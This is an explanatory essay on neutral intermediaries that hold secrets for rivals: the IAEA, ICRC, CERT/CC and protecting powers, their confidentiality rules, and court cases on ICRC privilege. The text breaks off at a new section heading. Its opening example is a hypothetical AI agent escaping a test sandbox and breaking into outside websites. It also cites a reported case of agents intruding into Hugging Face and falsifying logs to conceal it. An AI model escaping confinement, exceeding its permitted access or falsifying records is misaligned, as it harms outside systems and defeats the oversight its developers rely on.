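# Neutral intermediaries that hold sensitive information for rivals

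## What a confidential intermediary is and when rivals use one

A confidential intermediary is a third party that rivals entrust with information they will not give each other, and that promises to pass on only what the others need. Governments at war use such intermediaries, and so do competing software companies. Rivals need an intermediary when one side learns of a danger to both but would expose its own weaknesses by describing the danger fully.

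Suppose an AI agent escapes from a sealed test environment run by a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models). It gets out through a flaw in a common piece of software and starts breaking into outside websites. A competitor runs the same software, and the developer wants it to fix the flaw because another escape could damage networks that both companies depend on. But the competitor's engineers need details to fix it, including how the developer confines its agents, what it was testing and how many days passed before anyone noticed the escape. This example is hypothetical, but it resembles a reported incident. In 2026 the US broadcaster VOA relayed a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and had tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The US and China have since agreed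 to set up a channel for dangerous AI incidents, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The developer in this example is the *discloser*, the state, company or person that gives confidential information to the third party. The third party is the *custodian*, which decides what to pass on under agreed rules called its *mandate*. The mandate sets what the custodian may receive, what it must keep secret and what it may or must release. Whoever gets the released information is the *recipient*. Because a custodian decides what to pass on, it differs from a courier, who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing what is in it.

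### Four institutions that do this work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of a proposal that President Eisenhower made to the United Nations in December 1953. Eighty-one nations approved its Statute in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). Member states fund the agency through assessed contributions and give it accounts of their nuclear material. Its inspectors compare these accounts with what they find on site to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons, a process called safeguards.

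Five Swiss citizens founded the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva in 1863. It remains a private Swiss association, but states gave it a mandate through the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict. Governments help fund it. Switzerland recently gave 2 million francs for its work in Iran, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Iran*. ICRC staff learn what happens in prisons and behind front lines, and they normally raise abuses in private with the responsible authority.

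The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) collects reports of software flaws and passes them to the companies that can fix them. The US defence research agency DARPA set up its parent team at Carnegie Mellon University in November 1988, days after the Morris worm crippled much of the early internet. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists who led the response, told Gary Anthes of Communications of the ACM that the idea was to create a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public. The US government has provided most of the centre's funding, and the centre's website now names CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, as its sponsor.

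A protecting power is a state that represents another state's interests in a third country. It may carry diplomatic messages between the two and handles consular affairs for the absent state's citizens, and the absent state pays for the service. According to Swissinfo, Switzerland first took on the role in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, on behalf of Bavaria and Baden. It has represented the United States in Iran since 1980, and Swissinfo cites a 2012 estimate that it was charging the United States about 2 million francs a year. Of the four institutions, the protecting power is most like a courier because it has the least freedom to decide what the other side hears.

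### One report, from arrival to archive

In any field, a custodian has to receive, store and check information, release some of it, and record what it did. The escaped agent can serve as the test case.

The developer and the custodian have to agree on terms before the developer shares anything of substance, because the custodian cannot unlearn what it has been told. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, the centre forwards the reporter's name and contact details to the affected companies unless the reporter asks it not to. A reporter who wanted anonymity but had not read the policy would find this out only after the companies had those details.

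The custodian then has to store the full account where the competitor cannot reach it, and most of the protection consists of rules that people must follow. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute forbids the agency's staff to disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn through their duties. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, considers this duty of secrecy when it decides how to treat commercially sensitive information that the IAEA is to see.

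The custodian checks whether the account is true and whether the danger reaches beyond the discloser. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC tries to verify a report before it agrees to help, and it turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. The order of the steps can vary. In CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, analysts look for duplicates before they catalogue a report. Checking also puts the secret at some risk, because a custodian that lacks the expertise to judge, for example, how an AI agent broke out of a test environment must show the account to someone with that expertise.

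At the release stage, the competitor learns which software has the flaw, how the flaw works and how to fix it. It does not learn what the developer was testing or how long the escape went unnoticed, and it may not learn the developer's name. Withholding the developer's identity can be hard, because if only one company in the industry runs the software in a certain configuration, an accurate description of the flaw identifies that company.

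Finally, the custodian records what came in, what went out, to whom and on what grounds. Without this record, the developer could not establish whether the custodian had kept to its mandate. The record is also another copy of the secret, and the custodian controls only its own copies. McIntosh and Burr found in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that the IAEA kept documents closed in Vienna while researchers could read some of the same papers in American and British archives.

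### Three meanings of "neutral"

Rivals usually say they want a neutral custodian. "Neutral" can mean that the custodian takes no side, has no stake in the outcome, or has no power to punish, and an institution can have any one of these qualities without the others.

The ICRC is the clearest case of an intermediary that takes no side. It does not judge which party to a war is in the right, and its *Frequently asked questions* describe this as a way to get its staff through front lines. In May 2025 the warring parties in the Democratic Republic of Congo jointly asked it to act between them, and it moved 1,359 disarmed Congolese soldiers and their families from Goma to Kinshasa. By its own account, the parties would not have agreed to entrust the operation to the same organisation if it had taken sides. The ICRC still tells each party to a war privately where that party is breaking the law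 of war. Independence is a different quality, which the ICRC's *Back to basics* (2022) defines as making operational decisions autonomously. A body could favour neither rival and still take orders from a third government. The IAEA's Statute has a separate rule to prevent this, which forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency.

Having no stake in the outcome is much rarer. Switzerland sides with neither Washington nor Tehran, but the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Good offices* (2026) lists "if it serves Swiss interests" among the circumstances in which the country offers its services. Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator, argued in Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026) that the mandate was the main reason for Switzerland's soft line on Iran and its decision not to adopt certain European Union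 sanctions. Roland Rino Büchel, a member of parliament for the Swiss People's Party, answered that people overstate the mandate's importance and that in practice it mostly concerns services such as visas. If he is right, Switzerland has less of a stake in keeping the mandate than Roth supposes.

Intermediaries also depend on their funders. The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's annual budget and increasingly pay late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a Korea Times article by John Carlson and John Tilemann, the latter a former chief of staff to two of the agency's heads. In June 2026 the agency's Director General warned that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) repeated the warning and added that more than half the members had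 not yet paid. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons was missing a quarter of its budget that November, largely because of unpaid American dues. This dependence does not show that a funder has ever obtained anyone's secrets, but it gives a discloser reason to ask who could cut off the intermediary's money.

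The link between funding and access to information is more direct at CERT/CC. Its policy lists "sponsors" among the trusted parties it may tell about a flaw before publication, and its sponsor is a US government agency. This would probably bother a Chinese software company, though an American one may not mind. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) reports a related worry among board members of the CVE Program, which keeps the common list of known software flaws. They had long thought that relying on a single government sponsor hindered the programme's neutrality.

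An intermediary's power to punish affects what disclosers are willing to hand over. A protecting power has no such power and acts only with the consent of every party. The IAEA cannot send in troops or impose a fine, but its Statute obliges it to notify the UN Security Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence, so a state that reports to the IAEA has to take the Council into account. CERT/CC is not a regulator, but by default it publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, and a company with an unrepaired product may well feel that as a penalty. The weakest intermediary is not always the best, because a body that can neither compel nor punish learns only what disclosers choose to tell it. Such a body is suited to carrying messages but would be useless for checking whether a state is hiding plutonium.

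### When the arrangement pays

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why a discloser who would never speak to a rival might speak to a custodian. The units can stand for anything the discloser cares about.

| Choice | Benefit from the warning | Cost of what the rival learns | Expected cost of a full leak | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell the rival directly | 30 | 50 | 0 | −20 |
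| Tell a custodian | 24 | 5 | 20% × 50 = 10 | +9 |

The discloser would lose 20 by disclosing directly, so it stays silent and the rival remains exposed. Going through the custodian lowers the benefit to 24, because the rival gets less detail, but the discloser loses only 5 from the part that is released. There is also a 20% chance that the whole account gets out anyway, which adds an expected loss of 10. The discloser still comes out 9 ahead.

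The general condition is that the benefit minus the cost of the released part must exceed the leak probability $p$ times the loss from full exposure:

$$24 - 5 > 50p, \quad \text{so} \quad p < 0.38$$

Once the chance of a leak passes 38%, silence is the better choice again. (The sum counts a leak as costing 50 on top of the 5. If the 5 is already part of the 50, the threshold rises to about 42%.)

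The risk of a leak grows with every person who holds the secret. In an embargo, those told of a flaw agree to keep it secret while it awaits a fix. According to CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator*, the chance that an embargo fails "grows dramatically" as more parties join. CERT/CC's *How to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* adds that longer embargoes also leak more often. If ten organisations hold the full account and each has an independent 5% chance of letting it slip, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%, which is above the threshold.

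With the other numbers unchanged, including the 20% leak risk, the discloser's best choice depends on the loss from full exposure. If that loss is below about 14, the discloser does better to tell the other side directly, as allies often do. If it is above 95, even the custodian is too risky and the discloser says nothing. A custodian is useful between those values, where the parties distrust each other and the secret is damaging but not ruinous. It is therefore least likely to hear the most damaging secrets, unless it can reduce the leak risk or has the authority to demand them.

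This calculation leaves out delay and distrust. If the warning loses 3 units of value for every week the custodian spends checking it, the gain of 9 is gone after three weeks. A company that receives an anonymous warning with the details removed, and guesses that it comes from a competitor, may also suspect a trick to make it shut down a working system. If it acts on the warning only half the time, the expected benefit falls to 12 and the discloser ends up 3 worse off than if it had kept quiet. Removing details protects the discloser but makes the warning harder to believe, so recipients' willingness to act depends heavily on whether they trust the custodian's checking.

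The sum also covers only a single exchange, whereas most custodians deal with the same parties for years. Repeated dealings give a custodian a strong reason to be careful, because it can expect few further reports if it leaks once. They may also lead a rival that benefits from a warning one year to send one back the next. But a patient recipient can compare releases and work out some of what the custodian left out of each.

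## How the Red Cross keeps silent, and when it speaks

The ICRC has dealt with many of the same governments for decades, and it protects those relationships by saying very little in public about the prisons it visits. During a visit, the detaining state opens its cells and records to the ICRC, and prisoners describe how their guards treat them. The ICRC reports its findings mainly to the detaining state, because that state's officials can correct the problems. In wars between states, it has also sent reports on prisoner-of-war camps to the prisoners' own government, as it did in the Second World War.

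### Inside a detention visit

The ICRC will not begin visits until the authorities accept five conditions, which it calls non-negotiable. Its delegates must be able to see every detainee who falls under the Geneva Conventions or an access agreement, and to enter all premises the detainees use. They must be able to interview detainees of their choice in private and return as often as necessary. The authorities must also supply a complete list of detainees or let the delegates draw one up. These conditions make it harder to deceive the delegates. Authorities who could choose the interviewees would probably choose healthy ones, and a prisoner missing from every list could disappear without the delegates noticing.

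At the start of the visit, the delegates meet the commander or other officials in charge. They explain what they will do and collect the list of detainees and plans of the buildings. The officials describe how the place works and what has changed since the last visit. Prison staff then accompany the delegates through the cells, kitchens, exercise yards, punishment cells and interrogation rooms. The team often includes a doctor or an engineer, who can assess an infirmary or a water supply.

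After the tour, the delegates interview detainees in private. In talks with the authorities, they use what a detainee tells them only if that person has given informed consent, and they compare each account with other sources and with what they saw themselves. At a final meeting they tell the officials what they found, make recommendations and note the replies. A written report may follow. Under the guidelines in the ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), the report is for the authority it addresses, which may not pass any part of it to a third party or the public. ICRC staff sign a pledge of discretion. Under a policy that the ICRC (2013) published, whatever they learn at work belongs to the organisation, so they cannot use it as they see fit after leaving.

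In the war between Russia and Ukraine, the ICRC also hands families' letters to the authorities holding confirmed prisoners of war, according to its *Ukraine* (2026). It is much more reluctant to carry accusations. The 2005 guidelines allow it to pass one side's complaints about violations to the other only when the two have no other way to communicate.

### What silence buys

The ICRC believes that officials speak more frankly, and admit its delegates more readily, when they do not expect to read about the visit in a newspaper. In its answers to common questions, it predicts that if it published every discussion, authorities could withdraw access and detainees could disappear from all outside oversight. It also calls confidentiality a "functional necessity" for this work and says that detainees will share their concerns only if they trust its staff.

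In exchange, the Red Cross gives up public pressure, which other human rights organisations rely on. It also does not testify or supply confidential documents for legal proceedings. The guidelines acknowledge the danger that outsiders will misread its silence as a sign that conditions are satisfactory, or as tacit approval.

The 2012 policy refers readers to the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between an ethic of responsibility and an ethic of ultimate ends. The first holds an organisation to account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions, while the second follows a moral principle whatever the consequences. The ICRC defends its silence by the consequences, so the defence depends on whether silence helps detainees. Outsiders can hardly check this, because the ICRC keeps most of its successes secret along with its failures. Historians eventually get to see the files, but the rules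 in force in 2012 closed general files for 40 years and files with personal information for 60. When *A balancing act*, a history of access to the ICRC's archives, appeared in 2019, the public could see general files only up to 1975.

### When the ICRC goes public

The ICRC offers confidentiality if the authorities commit to taking its recommendations into account. If talks fail, its 2005 guidelines allow it to share its concerns with more people in stages.

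| Step | Who hears | What the ICRC reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential representations | The authority responsible | Its findings and recommendations |
| "Humanitarian mobilisation" | Governments, organisations or individuals with influence, if the ICRC trusts them to keep the secret | Confidential information, only as far as strictly necessary |
| Public declaration on the dialogue | Everyone | That the talks or the response are poor, with the problem described in general terms at most |
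| Public condemnation | Everyone | That acts attributable to a party violate international humanitarian law |

Public condemnation has four conditions, and the ICRC must find that all of them hold:

1. The violations are major and repeated, or likely to be repeated.
2. Delegates saw the violations themselves, or reliable and verifiable sources establish that they happened and how far they went.
3. Confidential representations, and humanitarian mobilisation where the ICRC tried it, have failed to stop them.
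4. Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened, in the long term as well as the short term.

The fourth condition leaves the most room for disagreement because it requires predicting how captors will treat their prisoners after the announcement. Two people could agree that a government tortures detainees and ignores every private appeal, yet disagree about whether a press conference would help or harm the prisoners. The 2012 policy loosens the test slightly by allowing the ICRC, in exceptional cases, to denounce major violations even without hope of a tangible result.

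If an authority publishes extracts from an ICRC report, the ICRC reserves the right to publish the whole report. Otherwise a government could release the paragraph praising a prison's new kitchens, withhold the pages on beatings, and make it seem that the ICRC approved of the prison.

The ICRC can also criticise policy in public without releasing what it found on its visits. After 20 years and well over 100 visits to the American detention centre at Guantánamo Bay, it called openly for the transfer of detainees whom the United States had already cleared to leave. The ICRC's *Israel and the occupied territories* (2025), issued before another release of hostages and detainees during the Gaza ceasefire, called degrading treatment during such operations "unacceptable".

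### Two leaks and a break-in

In October 2003 ICRC delegates visiting Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison near Baghdad, found detainees naked in dark, empty cells. They broke off the visit to demand an explanation. In February 2004 the ICRC gave the American-led occupation authorities a report on ill-treatment in Iraq. The Wall Street Journal obtained the report and published it in May, days after American television had shown soldiers' photographs of the abuse. The leaker was never publicly identified. The ICRC objected that it had not agreed to publication, then confirmed that it had raised its concerns with the occupying forces repeatedly during 2003. The army had already opened a criminal inquiry in January 2004, after another soldier handed over the photographs, so the leak did not start the prosecutions of the soldiers in them.

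The second report concerned fourteen men whom the CIA had moved from secret prisons to Guantánamo Bay in 2006. Delegates interviewed them there, and the ICRC sent its findings to the CIA in February 2007. None of them had had any contact with their families, and the ICRC concluded that they had in effect become missing persons. It also found that the CIA's treatment of many of them in custody amounted to torture. The American journalist Mark Danner published extracts in the New York Review of Books in March 2009 and the full text soon afterwards, without naming his source. That April the Obama administration released the legal memos that had authorised the CIA's methods, but it did so in response to a lawsuit.

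Neither leak ended the visits to Guantánamo. A captor may forgive a leak if it does not believe the custodian was responsible, though two cases involving one government are weak evidence for a general rule. The prisoners had more to lose, since they had spoken in confidence and had no say in the publication.

In January 2022 the ICRC discovered that intruders had broken into servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their relatives and detainees. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected the records. The intruders had entered in November 2021 through a software flaw that the ICRC had not patched, although a fix was available. The ICRC never publicly identified them, but said they had written some of their code specifically for its servers. It took the systems offline, which disrupted its work of reuniting families, and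 appealed to the intruders not to share or sell the data. A month later it reported no sign that anyone had published or traded the records. The ICRC's pledge of discretion could not bind outsiders, and storing so many records together had made a single break-in far more damaging.

### Does silence protect abusers?

Abu Ghraib gave critics a strong case, because ICRC delegates had seen abuse there about six months before the public learned of it and the organisation's protests had not ended it. An older case still weighs on the ICRC. In October 1942, when it had reports of the Nazi deportations, its governing committee considered a public appeal and decided against it. According to *A balancing act*, the ICRC came under pressure from 1945 onwards over its failure to gain access to many concentration camps. Most of the criticism came from Jewish communities in Europe and the United States.

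The ICRC replies that it confronts abusers privately, and that public condemnation is one tool among many and not always the most effective. This argument is strongest where delegates have regular access that they could lose, and weaker where a government has already denied them access, as has happened in two of the largest recent wars.

The ICRC confirmed in September 2026 that it had had no access to prisoners of war in Russia since 2024, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, *Red Cross says no access to Ukrainian POWs in two years* (2026). UN investigators have gathered evidence of systematic torture in Russian detention, which Russia denies. Since the full-scale invasion the ICRC had visited more than 9,800 prisoners on both sides, most of them in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026). Stanovych (2026) reported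 in the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press that about 1,500 captives whom Russia never confirmed as prisoners of war now face prosecution (*Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024*).

Gyunduz Mamedov (2026), a former deputy prosecutor general of Ukraine, argues that Russia's conduct has long met the ICRC's own conditions for going beyond confidential talks. The guidelines partly support him, because they allow for public condemnation when the authorities are inaccessible and only public pressure could help. But delegates who are barred have no first-hand knowledge, so the ICRC would have to rely on returned prisoners and other sources it can verify. It would also risk losing the channel for letters. Mamedov accepts that outsiders cannot follow the ICRC's private approaches to other governments, so they cannot tell how many of its less public measures it has already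 used. The ICRC's statement in September covered only access, not how Russia treats its prisoners, much as the guidelines prescribe for a public declaration on failing talks.

The ICRC visited Palestinian prisoners in Israel for decades until the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Freiberg's *Red Cross meets officials at Israeli detention facility* reports that Israel then stopped the visits, giving as one reason that Hamas would not let the ICRC see the hostages in Gaza. In October 2025 the defence minister barred the visits by order. *Red Cross visits to imprisoned terrorists slated to resume*, published by the pro-Israel news service JNS, attributes the order to a warning from the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, that Red Cross staff could pass information to prisoners. Such a captor worries about the private interviews. Detainees talk because no guard is listening, but this also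 means the captor cannot check what the delegate tells them.

The ICRC could not visit the hostages, and critics told it to use its leverage over Hamas. *Hostages, humanity, and hard choices*, a Washington Examiner article defending the ICRC, answers that the organisation's only real tool is persuasion. ICRC teams met new and objectionable conditions each time they arrived to collect hostages, and they always chose to complete the collection.

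In June 2026 Israel's High Court ruled unanimously that the ban was unlawful, but it set no date for visits to resume. The following month the Israel Prison Service issued an order limiting the ICRC to 20 prisoners a year at each facility, according to Sharon's *High Court gives government 2 weeks to specify terms*. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel, which had brought the original petition, objected that guards could easily work out who had complained. De-identification, the removal of details that show who made a report, does little to protect a prisoner who is one of only 20 people the delegates met. The government said it needed the limits to carry out the ruling under new security requirements.

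On 9 September an ICRC team toured part of an Israeli military detention facility without meeting any detainees. In late October the ICRC confirmed that Israel had given it a list of detainees, the first complete information on Gazans since the war began, according to Yohanan's *For first time since Oct. 7, Red Cross confirms it received list*. A Palestinian association for missing persons called the list incomplete, according to Libnanews' *Palestinian prisoners*, though some families learned from it that their relatives were alive. In early November the ICRC was still negotiating for visits. Meanwhile, it interviews released detainees about their treatment and uses what it learns in private talks with the Israeli authorities.

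## Protecting the intermediary from courts and subpoenas

ICRC staff sign a pledge of discretion, but it does not bind a judge. If a court could order delegates to describe what they saw in a prison, a government that let them in would also be helping any prosecutor who later charged its officers. Many governments would probably refuse access. A court can obtain a custodian's secrets through a subpoena, which is an order to testify or hand over documents, or from an insider who wants to talk. The leading case on the ICRC began with such an insider.

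### The interpreter who wanted to testify

During the Bosnian war, an interpreter went with ICRC delegates to detention sites in Bosanski Šamac and to a prisoner exchange. He later contacted prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court in The Hague. They were preparing to try Blagoje Simić and several other men on charges that included the murder, torture and deportation of non-Serb civilians, and they considered the interpreter's evidence important for proving some of them guilty. In February 1999 they asked the judges, in a confidential filing, whether he could testify about what he had seen.

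The judges' decision, ICTY (1999), sets out the ICRC's objections. The ICRC argued that the information belonged to it because the interpreter had learned it on duty, and that his own wish to speak could not change that. It predicted that warring parties would bar its delegates if they thought the delegates might become witnesses. General Sir Rupert Smith supported this prediction with an example from 1995, when the Bosnian Serbs agreed with the ICRC on the evacuation of civilians from the enclave of Žepa. He thought they agreed because they saw the ICRC as independent, and that the civilians would otherwise most likely have died. The ICRC conceded that nobody could fully verify its prediction, because it had not given evidence in court.

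The prosecutors answered that no legal rule allowed the ICRC to stop a willing witness from testifying. They proposed seven measures to keep his appearance secret. The ICRC said that even the suggestion that it had supplied evidence would cause harm, regardless of who was in the courtroom.

In July 1999 Judges Patrick Robinson and Mohamed Bennouna, a majority of the three-judge chamber, sided with the ICRC. They reasoned in four steps:

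1. Information that someone gathers while doing an organisation's work can be considered the organisation's, so the ICRC was entitled to object.
2. The tribunal's own rules allowed the judges to admit any relevant evidence, but those rules could not override customary international law. This is the body of unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.
3. The Geneva Conventions give the ICRC tasks such as visiting prisoners, and must therefore also give it the means to carry them out. Silence in court is one of those means, so states that joined the Conventions took on a duty to keep the ICRC's information out of legal proceedings.
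4. The ratification of the Conventions by 188 states showed that they believed in this duty. Their practice matched it, for instance in agreements exempting ICRC staff from testifying. Together the belief and the practice made a customary rule, which bound the tribunal as well.

The majority found no exception in this rule, so they barred the interpreter's evidence without weighing his importance to the case or considering the protective measures.

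Most of the argument depends on the third step, which in turn depends on the ICRC's prediction about access. The judges assessed that prediction only in general terms, mainly from two affidavits the ICRC had supplied. The fourth step is more debatable because it relies on inferring a belief about courtroom testimony from the ratification of treaties that do not expressly address such testimony.

Judge David Hunt, the third member of the chamber, disputed the inference in a separate opinion (ICTY 1999). He argued that states that exempted ICRC staff from testifying in their own courts had not thereby agreed to exempt them before international criminal courts. The ICRC itself had let three delegates submit written answers to the Nuremberg tribunal in 1946. Hunt also argued that if only a delegate could prove a defendant's innocence, the majority's rule would send that defendant to prison unless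 the ICRC let the delegate testify. He did not think anyone's liberty should depend on "the very body whose interests are at stake". He was also concerned about trials of exceptional importance in which only a delegate's evidence could prove guilt.

Hunt wanted judges to weigh the ICRC's need for secrecy against the need for the evidence in each case, though he expected the need for evidence to prevail only rarely. He thought the balance clearly favoured the ICRC in this case. All three judges agreed that the interpreter should not testify, but they disagreed about whether the need for evidence could ever outweigh the ICRC's need for secrecy.

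### Rule 73 and its consultations

States wrote the privilege into the rules of the permanent International Criminal Court (ICC) in September 2002. Rule 73, reprinted in the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Simic et al*, makes privileged any information that the ICRC obtains through its work, including what former staff know. The court may use this information only if it already appears in the ICRC's public statements and documents, or if the ICRC agrees to release it or, after consultations, does not object in writing to its release.

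Suppose an ICRC delegate saw burns on a prisoner's arms and the ICC later tries the prison's commander. If the judges decide that the delegate's evidence is of great importance, they must consult the ICRC and seek a cooperative solution. Both sides must consider the circumstances of the case, the relevance of the evidence, whether someone else could supply it, the interests of justice and of victims, and the work of both institutions. If the ICRC still objects in writing, the delegate does not testify. But the prisoner can testify, as can a guard who saw the same burns, because the privilege does not cover evidence acquired independently of the ICRC.

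An American military judge later suggested that Rule 73 seems to permit the kind of weighing that Hunt wanted. The text supports the ICRC's view that the privilege is absolute, since a finding that evidence is of great importance leads only to consultations, and nothing in the rule lets the judges override a written objection. The consultations still put pressure on the ICRC, because to withhold the evidence it has to refuse judges who have told it the evidence is of great importance.

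No other organisation has the ICRC's privilege at the ICC. In an April 2015 memorandum, the ICRC (2016) quoted a ruling by the UN tribunal for Rwanda that the privilege comes from the ICRC's unique role under the Geneva Conventions. A new custodian in another field therefore could not simply claim it.

### The government's copy

Exempting ICRC delegates from testifying does not protect the reports that the ICRC has already sent to governments. The five men accused of organising the attacks of 11 September 2001 sought such reports while facing the death penalty before a US military commission at Guantánamo Bay.

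The defendants' lawyers had asked to inspect the prison, and prosecutors replied that the ICRC already visited it regularly. That reply gave the lawyers the idea of requesting all correspondence between the ICRC and the Defense Department about the defendants' confinement. They hoped to find grounds for sparing their clients' lives if they were convicted. At a hearing in June 2013, according to PBS, one defence lawyer stressed that they were not asking the ICRC for its records or testimony, because the government had the documents.

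The ICRC intervened to claim an absolute privilege. Prosecutors also rejected that claim but insisted on reading the reports before the defence did. Just Security reported that a senior Pentagon official had sworn that department policy barred him from sharing the reports with either side.

In November 2013 the judge, Colonel James Pohl, ruled that the ICRC has no absolute privilege under American law. Dvaladze reproduces his order in *United States of America v. Khalid Shaikh Mohammad et al*. Congress and the president had given the ICRC special recognition, but neither had specifically granted it a right to withhold evidence. Pohl knew of no national court that had recognised such a right. American courts had kept ICRC reports from the public under an exemption in the freedom of information law, but that exemption does not determine what a defendant may see.

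Pohl also applied a test from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, which American courts use to decide whether to protect a confidential relationship. Under the test, people must have spoken in confidence, the relationship must need that confidence, and the community must want to foster the relationship. Pohl thought the ICRC did well on all three conditions. The test also requires that disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court reach a correct result. On this last condition, he emphasised that these defendants could be executed, whereas those in The Hague had faced prison.

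The military commission's judge ordered the government to deliver its correspondence with the ICRC to the court under seal, without letting the prosecutors look at it, so that he could review it privately and decide what was relevant to the defence. He did not hand over the reports, but the ICRC had still lost the power to decide who would read them. Although the ruling does not bind ordinary American courts, lawyers elsewhere can cite it against the ICRC's claim to confidentiality.

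Part of the disagreement is over how to read the international cases. The ICRC's memorandum treats a 2002 decision of the ICTY's appeals chamber as confirming the Simić ruling. Pohl pointed out that the 2002 case concerned a war correspondent and that the judges had cited Simić only as an example. The Rwandan tribunal had dealt three times with a witness whose ties to the Red Cross were in dispute. In 2004 it did not need to rule on the privilege because neither the ICRC nor the Belgian Red Cross objected to his testimony, and it later found that he had not been an ICRC employee. Pohl concluded that these decisions gave him little to rely on. He was right that they left the privilege's limits unsettled, but he overstated the point in calling the international cases "inconsistent", since none of the decisions he discussed had rejected the privilege.

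### What national law adds

The ICRC's best answer to the problem at Guantánamo is to get each government to promise in writing to keep its reports out of legal proceedings. By April 2015 it had privileges and immunities in 103 countries and was negotiating agreements with 13 more. In its newer agreements, the government makes this promise unless the ICRC consents in writing to the reports' use. The promise covers the government's own copies, which were the weak point at Guantánamo.

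Canada is a harder case because the ICRC has no order giving it immunities under the *Foreign Missions and International Organizations Act* (1991). Justice Canada's May 2026 version of the Act lists such orders for the IAEA and several fisheries commissions. The ICRC's lawyers would probably have to argue from customary international law, which Canadian courts treat as part of the common law unless a statute conflicts with it. If the Simić majority was right, the privilege may already apply in Canada.

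The opposing argument is that the Simić rule concerned an international tribunal and rested on a weak inference about what states believed. Hunt allowed that agreements between states and the ICRC might support an absolute privilege in national courts, but a country without such an agreement is a poor example of the practice. Canadian judges also use Wigmore's test when someone claims a new kind of privilege, so they could protect the ICRC in one trial and order disclosure in the next. The ICRC could therefore hardly guarantee confidentiality to a government before a visit.

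### The IAEA and a university in Pittsburgh

The IAEA has more conventional protection because states created it by treaty. Under a 1959 agreement on its privileges and immunities, its archives and the documents it holds are inviolable wherever they are, and its officials are immune from legal process for their official acts. The agency must waive an official's immunity if it believes the immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm its interests. The agreement binds only the states that accept it.

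Immunity stops a court from forcing the custodian to testify, but it does not necessarily make the evidence inadmissible. In the Simić case, nobody was trying to compel the ICRC or its interpreter, so immunity alone would not have kept him from testifying. A privilege like the ICRC's also blocks testimony from people who are willing to give it. For the IAEA, the main restraint on a former inspector who is willing to talk is the duty of secrecy in the agency's own rules.

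CERT/CC has neither the ICRC's privilege nor the IAEA's immunity. It is part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which American courts can subpoena like any other university.

In 2014 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute was researching Tor, a network that hides internet users' addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. The institute ran some of those computers and recorded the address of Brian Farrell, whom prosecutors accused of helping to run the online drug market Silk Road 2.0. In a February 2016 order in Farrell's case, the federal judge Richard Jones wrote that the Defense Department had funded the research and that investigators had obtained the address by subpoenaing the institute. He refused to make the government disclose more about its relationship with the institute, reasoning that Tor users have no reasonable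 expectation of privacy in their internet addresses.

The order left open whether the FBI had paid the university. In November 2015 the Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the network, had alleged that the FBI paid the university at least $1 million to attack Tor's users. The FBI called the allegation inaccurate. The university said it complied with lawful subpoenas and received no funding for doing so.

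The subpoena described in the order shows that investigators can use ordinary legal process to get sensitive data from CERT/CC's parent institution. The institute's researchers had collected that data themselves, so the subpoena is not evidence that CERT/CC gave up a flaw report that a company had sent in confidence. But a foreign company deciding whether to report a flaw would have reason to ask how CERT/CC could legally resist a similar demand for its files.

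### Whose secret is it?

Only the client can waive the protection of what a lawyer and client tell each other. Hunt wrote that the ICRC's claim would treat its staff like lawyers bound by professional secrecy, which puts the ICRC itself in the client's place. He found no other absolute protection common to most legal systems that would cover the ICRC. Under its memorandum, only the ICRC can waive its privilege, so neither a prisoner who talked to a delegate nor the government that let the delegate into the prison can do so. The ICRC will consider a waiver if it believes that silence would impede justice and that speaking would not harm its work.

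At Guantánamo, the ICRC asked the judge to refuse five defendants the government's copies of ICRC reports, which they wanted for their defence. All five were among the fourteen former CIA prisoners whom ICRC delegates had interviewed after their transfer there. If the right to confidentiality had belonged to each prisoner, a defendant could have released his own account. But a prison report combines what many people said and saw, so releasing one prisoner's part might identify another who had asked for secrecy.

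A discloser with the right to release information can also be pressured to use that right. If a company can release its own incident report, a regulator or customer can demand the report and treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. A company without that power avoids this pressure but must accept the custodian's decision about release. The ICRC's test for a waiver protects the ICRC's ability to work, and disclosers cannot veto the release of evidence that would hurt them.

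## How IAEA inspectors limit and guard what they learn

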